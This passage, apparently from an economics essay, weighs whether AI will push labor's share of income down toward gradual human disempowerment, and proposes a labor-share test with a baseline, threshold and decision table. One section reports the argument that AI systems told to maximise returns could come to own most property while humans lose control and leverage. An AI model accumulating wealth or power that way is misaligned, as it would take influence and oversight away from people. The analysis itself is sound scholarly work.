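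### Demand for human work

Some people may want human performers, cooks or priests even when machines are just as good. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labor share high. Let K be the goods that machines provide and L the amount of human work, and let a consumer's satisfaction be

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

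Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, while human work can provide at most one. If the quantity of machines (K) grows while the quantity of labor (L) stays at 1, and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to consumers, labor receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Labor's share rises because once people have more machine-made goods than they can enjoy, they spend their money on human work, which is still scarce.

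Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen. The formula treats machine-made goods as a single product, but inventors keep creating new ones. The original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today because it lost sales to many alternatives rather than to one rival. Human entertainment also takes time that people could spend on something better, and other things, such as natural beaches, would be scarce too. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are now less than 0.6% of American GDP. He concludes that demand for human work will probably slow the fall in labor's share but not reverse it.

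He adds that a few star performers could keep the labor share from falling while typical wages shrink relative to GDP. He also notes that wages could rise in absolute terms while their share of income approached zero.

A more basic objection is that Trammell and Patel assume people will still own the capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi calls it unrealistic to expect humans to keep their property rights and stay in control once AI outperforms them at everything. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own property, those instructed to seek the highest returns will end up with most of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical parallel from Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The parallel shows that owning the old kind of capital may not be enough to keep power, though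 in that case the power passed to other people.

### Organized resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. These scenarios include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them, so society slides toward catastrophe with almost no opposition. Like Merton, he points to Marx, whose analysis helped workers organize and so changed the society it described. He expects AI forecasts to do the same. Unions in creative industries have already struck over AI, and he thinks displaced professionals may organize more effectively than the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He calls the point at which such reactions redirect AI's development a "social singularity".

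He concedes that the direct effect of machine breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

The best reply to him comes from an earlier paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Past resistance worked largely because the powerful needed the people who resisted. Strikes hurt employers who had no other workers, and governments made concessions to people whose taxes and military service they depended on. An employer with AI workers can ignore a strike, and a government with automated surveillance and police can stop a revolt early. Redistribution has a similar weakness, because people who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes or military service.

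Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some political power through their ability to cause destruction, even if nobody needs their labor. Kulveit replied that this ability would lose its value too, and thezvi agrees.

The reply is convincing once AI has replaced most workers, but much less so earlier, when strikes and votes still work. Much therefore depends on whether people resist in time. In the chart from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so workers might have little reason to resist while they still have leverage. Jedlička would answer that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened to them. Bismarck's government acted on expectations when it introduced health insurance.

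Differences between countries also support Jedlička's view. He expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Corrected labor shares in rich countries have already diverged, although they could all buy the same machines. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that restrain AI will fall behind those that don't. Countries faced that pressure with earlier technology too, and it did not make their labor shares converge.

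### Two opposite mistakes

The history of the capital-concentration thesis contains two errors that people could repeat with gradual disempowerment.

| | Capital-concentration thesis | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing it too early | By the 1960s, most economists thought stable labor shares and falling top incomes had refuted it. American data later moved the other way. | Treating rising wages as a refutation, although wages can rise at first even if the claim is true. |
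| Crediting it too easily | Treating the United States since 1980 as proof, although accumulation was probably not the main cause. | Treating a record-low labor share as proof, although the decline began decades before modern AI. |

The two errors may not be equally serious. Ownership became less concentrated after 1914, so concentration has been reversed at least once. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence could be permanent. If so, it makes sense to take precautions early, on weaker evidence than one would need to believe the claim. But that does not make a falling labor share stronger evidence for the claim.

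### A sample test

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) argues that people mostly describe such risks in vague terms, without concrete steps from today's systems to the harm. The test below covers one step, from AI doing more of the work to labor receiving less of the income. Its numbers are illustrative, but anyone who uses them must adopt them before the data arrive.

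- **Indicator:** employees' pay as a share of American gross domestic income. A net share suited Marx better, but Kulveit and colleagues refer to GDP, and output that goes to replacing worn-out AI chips is also output that people do not receive.
- **Baseline:** 50.9% in 2025. If the trend since 2000 continues, the share will be about 49% in 2035.
- **Date:** the average for 2034 to 2036, as published after the annual update of 2037.
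- **Threshold:** below 45%, which would be a fall about three times as fast as the trend.
- **Mechanism evidence:** AI's share of income reaches 10%, counting the required return and depreciation on AI hardware and software but not the wages or economic profits of AI companies. Labor's share of costs also falls, and it falls most in industries that adopted AI early.

| Employees' share of income | AI's share is 10% or more | AI's share is below 10% |
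|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Supports the claim, if the cost and industry evidence agrees | Right outcome, probably for another reason |
| 45% to 49% | Undecided | Undecided |
| 49% or more | Counts against the claim | AI has probably replaced too little work for a test |

The result in the bottom left would be the most damaging. It would mean AI had become a large part of the economy without speeding up the decline in labor's share, perhaps because it replaced other capital or created new work for people. The result in the top right would repeat what happened to Piketty's theory in the United States.

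In the bottom-right outcome, supporters could keep postponing the test, so they would have to record that the change had not come by 2036 and name a new date in advance. A low AI share of income could also be misleading, because very cheap AI could replace many workers while accounting for little income. A survey of which tasks AI performs should therefore accompany the income data.

Even a result in the top left would show only that people earn a smaller share of the income from production, not that they have lost influence over the economy. Showing a loss of influence would require further evidence, such as consumer spending falling well below 70% of GDP or AI systems making a larger share of major corporate decisions.
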